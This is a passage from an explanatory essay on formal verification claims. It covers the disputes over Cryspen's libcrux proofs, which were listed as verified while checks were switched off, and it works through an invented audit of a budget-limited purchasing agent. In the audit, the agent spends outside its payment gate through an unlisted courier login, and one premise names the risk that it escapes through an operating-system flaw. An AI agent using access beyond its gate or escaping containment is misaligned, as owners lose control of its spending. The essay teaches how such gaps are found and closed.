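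Symbolic Software then examined the verified part. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* ("CE Labs" is Cryspen) reports two mistakes in a specification and one false lemma. The specification's formula for decompressing numbers should turn 0 into 0 but gave 832 in one setting. The lemma stated that certain numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit into a single bit, which can hold only 0 or 1.

A working check would have exposed the lemma at once. But according to Symbolic Software, the project's default settings made the checker accept the proofs in the relevant modules without checking them, and no automatic process ever ran the full check. The project's status page still listed these modules as verified.

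The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Symbolic Software found the three errors in the specification and the proofs, and its post reports no corresponding fault in the code that runs, so Bhargavan's statement could be true of that code. But users had been told that the code was machine-checked, and with the check switched off, the build would also have accepted incorrect code.

The parties also disagree about how they treated each other. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them. Bhargavan asked reviewers to be constructive and patient while Cryspen investigated. In March, Cryspen fixed two more errors in its digital signature code that Symbolic Software (2026) had reported. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach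 Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*).

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in two Cryspen libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the Cryspen and Amazon projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented what was verified and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

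The dispute later moved to the software that translates libcrux into the language of its proofs. *The Verification Facade* (2026), by Symbolic Software, is about this translator, which Bhargavan had already listed among the things users have to trust. Tom's Hardware notes that Google DeepMind avoided one such dependence for Signal by proving properties of the compiled program itself.

An auditor can catch the libcrux problem by rechecking every proof from a clean copy, with no modules exempt, and comparing the list of checked modules with the code the customer will run. The acceptance procedure for Lean proofs does part of this by rejecting placeholders.

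Verification also catches errors that other methods miss. When Apple verified its code for the same signature standard, it found a missing step that could occasionally cause wrong output. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that ordinary testing would probably not have found the error. Apple corrected the code before releasing it. The company still combines proofs with conventional tests.

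### Who answers for each premise?

By this point, the auditor has a list of premises with different kinds of support. An assurance case organizes them as a tree, with the overall claim at the top, the premises it depends on below it, and the evidence for each premise below that.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose marking each premise to show how the parties deal with it. The parties may have a proof of it from stated assumptions, or they may make a named party responsible for keeping it true, supplying evidence and answering for any failure. They may also reduce the risk through testing or monitoring, or accept it and record that they have done so. A premise can have more than one mark. For example, a payment provider may promise to respect its limits while the owner also compares the provider's statements with the ledger.

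Making someone responsible for a premise doesn't make it true. If the provider overcharges the family and later refunds the money, the agent's spending still went over the budget. If the family's passport has reached a stranger, a refund doesn't undo the disclosure.

If the provider changes who may use the payment credentials after the audit, the owner can follow the tree's branches from the premise about access to see which guarantees depend on it, without repeating the whole audit.

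### An audit of an invented claim

Suppose a vendor advertises a purchasing agent as "mathematically proven never to exceed its monthly budget". One customer's budget is 50,000 euros. The vendor supplies a Lean proof and a signed log of the past six months, in which no monthly total exceeds 50,000 euros.

The auditor first examines the log, which covers only past payments that somebody recorded. The Lean theorem is stronger evidence because it shows that no sequence of permitted payments can take the month's recorded total above 50,000. The auditor rechecks the proof from a clean copy, and it passes.

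Next, the auditor switches off the gate. The agent can no longer pay suppliers, but it can still order deliveries, because it has a login for a courier company that charges the same card. None of these deliveries are in the log. The vendor's claim has already failed, but the auditor continues to find everything that needs fixing.

To test coverage, the auditor interrupts 300 payments halfway through. The tool retries each one and never pays twice, so the rate of double payments under these conditions is probably below 1%. Fidelity is worse because the ledger records only the authorized amount, while the payment provider's terms let merchants charge up to 2% more to allow for exchange rates. A recorded total of 50,000 could therefore mean actual charges of 51,000. To check adequacy, the auditor asks the customer's finance department what "monthly budget" means. The department agrees with the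 formal rule, which counts each payment in the month when the gate authorizes it.

The auditor rejects the claim. The evidence supports only a narrower one, that the amounts authorized through the gate never total more than 50,000 euros in a month. To fix this, the vendor has to put the courier login behind the gate and enter every payment in the ledger at 102% of its authorized amount. The agent can then authorize only about 49,020 euros of purchases a month. After these repairs, the assurance case looks like this:

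| Premise | How the parties deal with it | Evidence or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted payments keep the recorded total within 50,000 | Proof | The Lean theorem, which the auditor has checked again |
| The tool never pays twice after an interruption | Testing | 300 interrupted payments without a failure |
| Merchants charge at most 2% above the authorized amount | Responsibility of the payment provider | The provider's terms, and a monthly comparison of its statements with the ledger |
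| Only the gate can use the card and the courier login | Responsibility of the vendor | A list of all credentials, and a repeat of the test with the gate off |
| The agent can't escape through an unknown flaw in the operating system | Accepted risk | A cap at the bank, which limits the loss |

The auditor can now approve the claim that, as long as these premises hold, the agent keeps card spending within 50,000 euros a month. The vendor has to publish the premises with the claim and remove the word "never". If the payment provider raises its margin from 2% to 3%, the approval lapses until the vendor updates the ledger.
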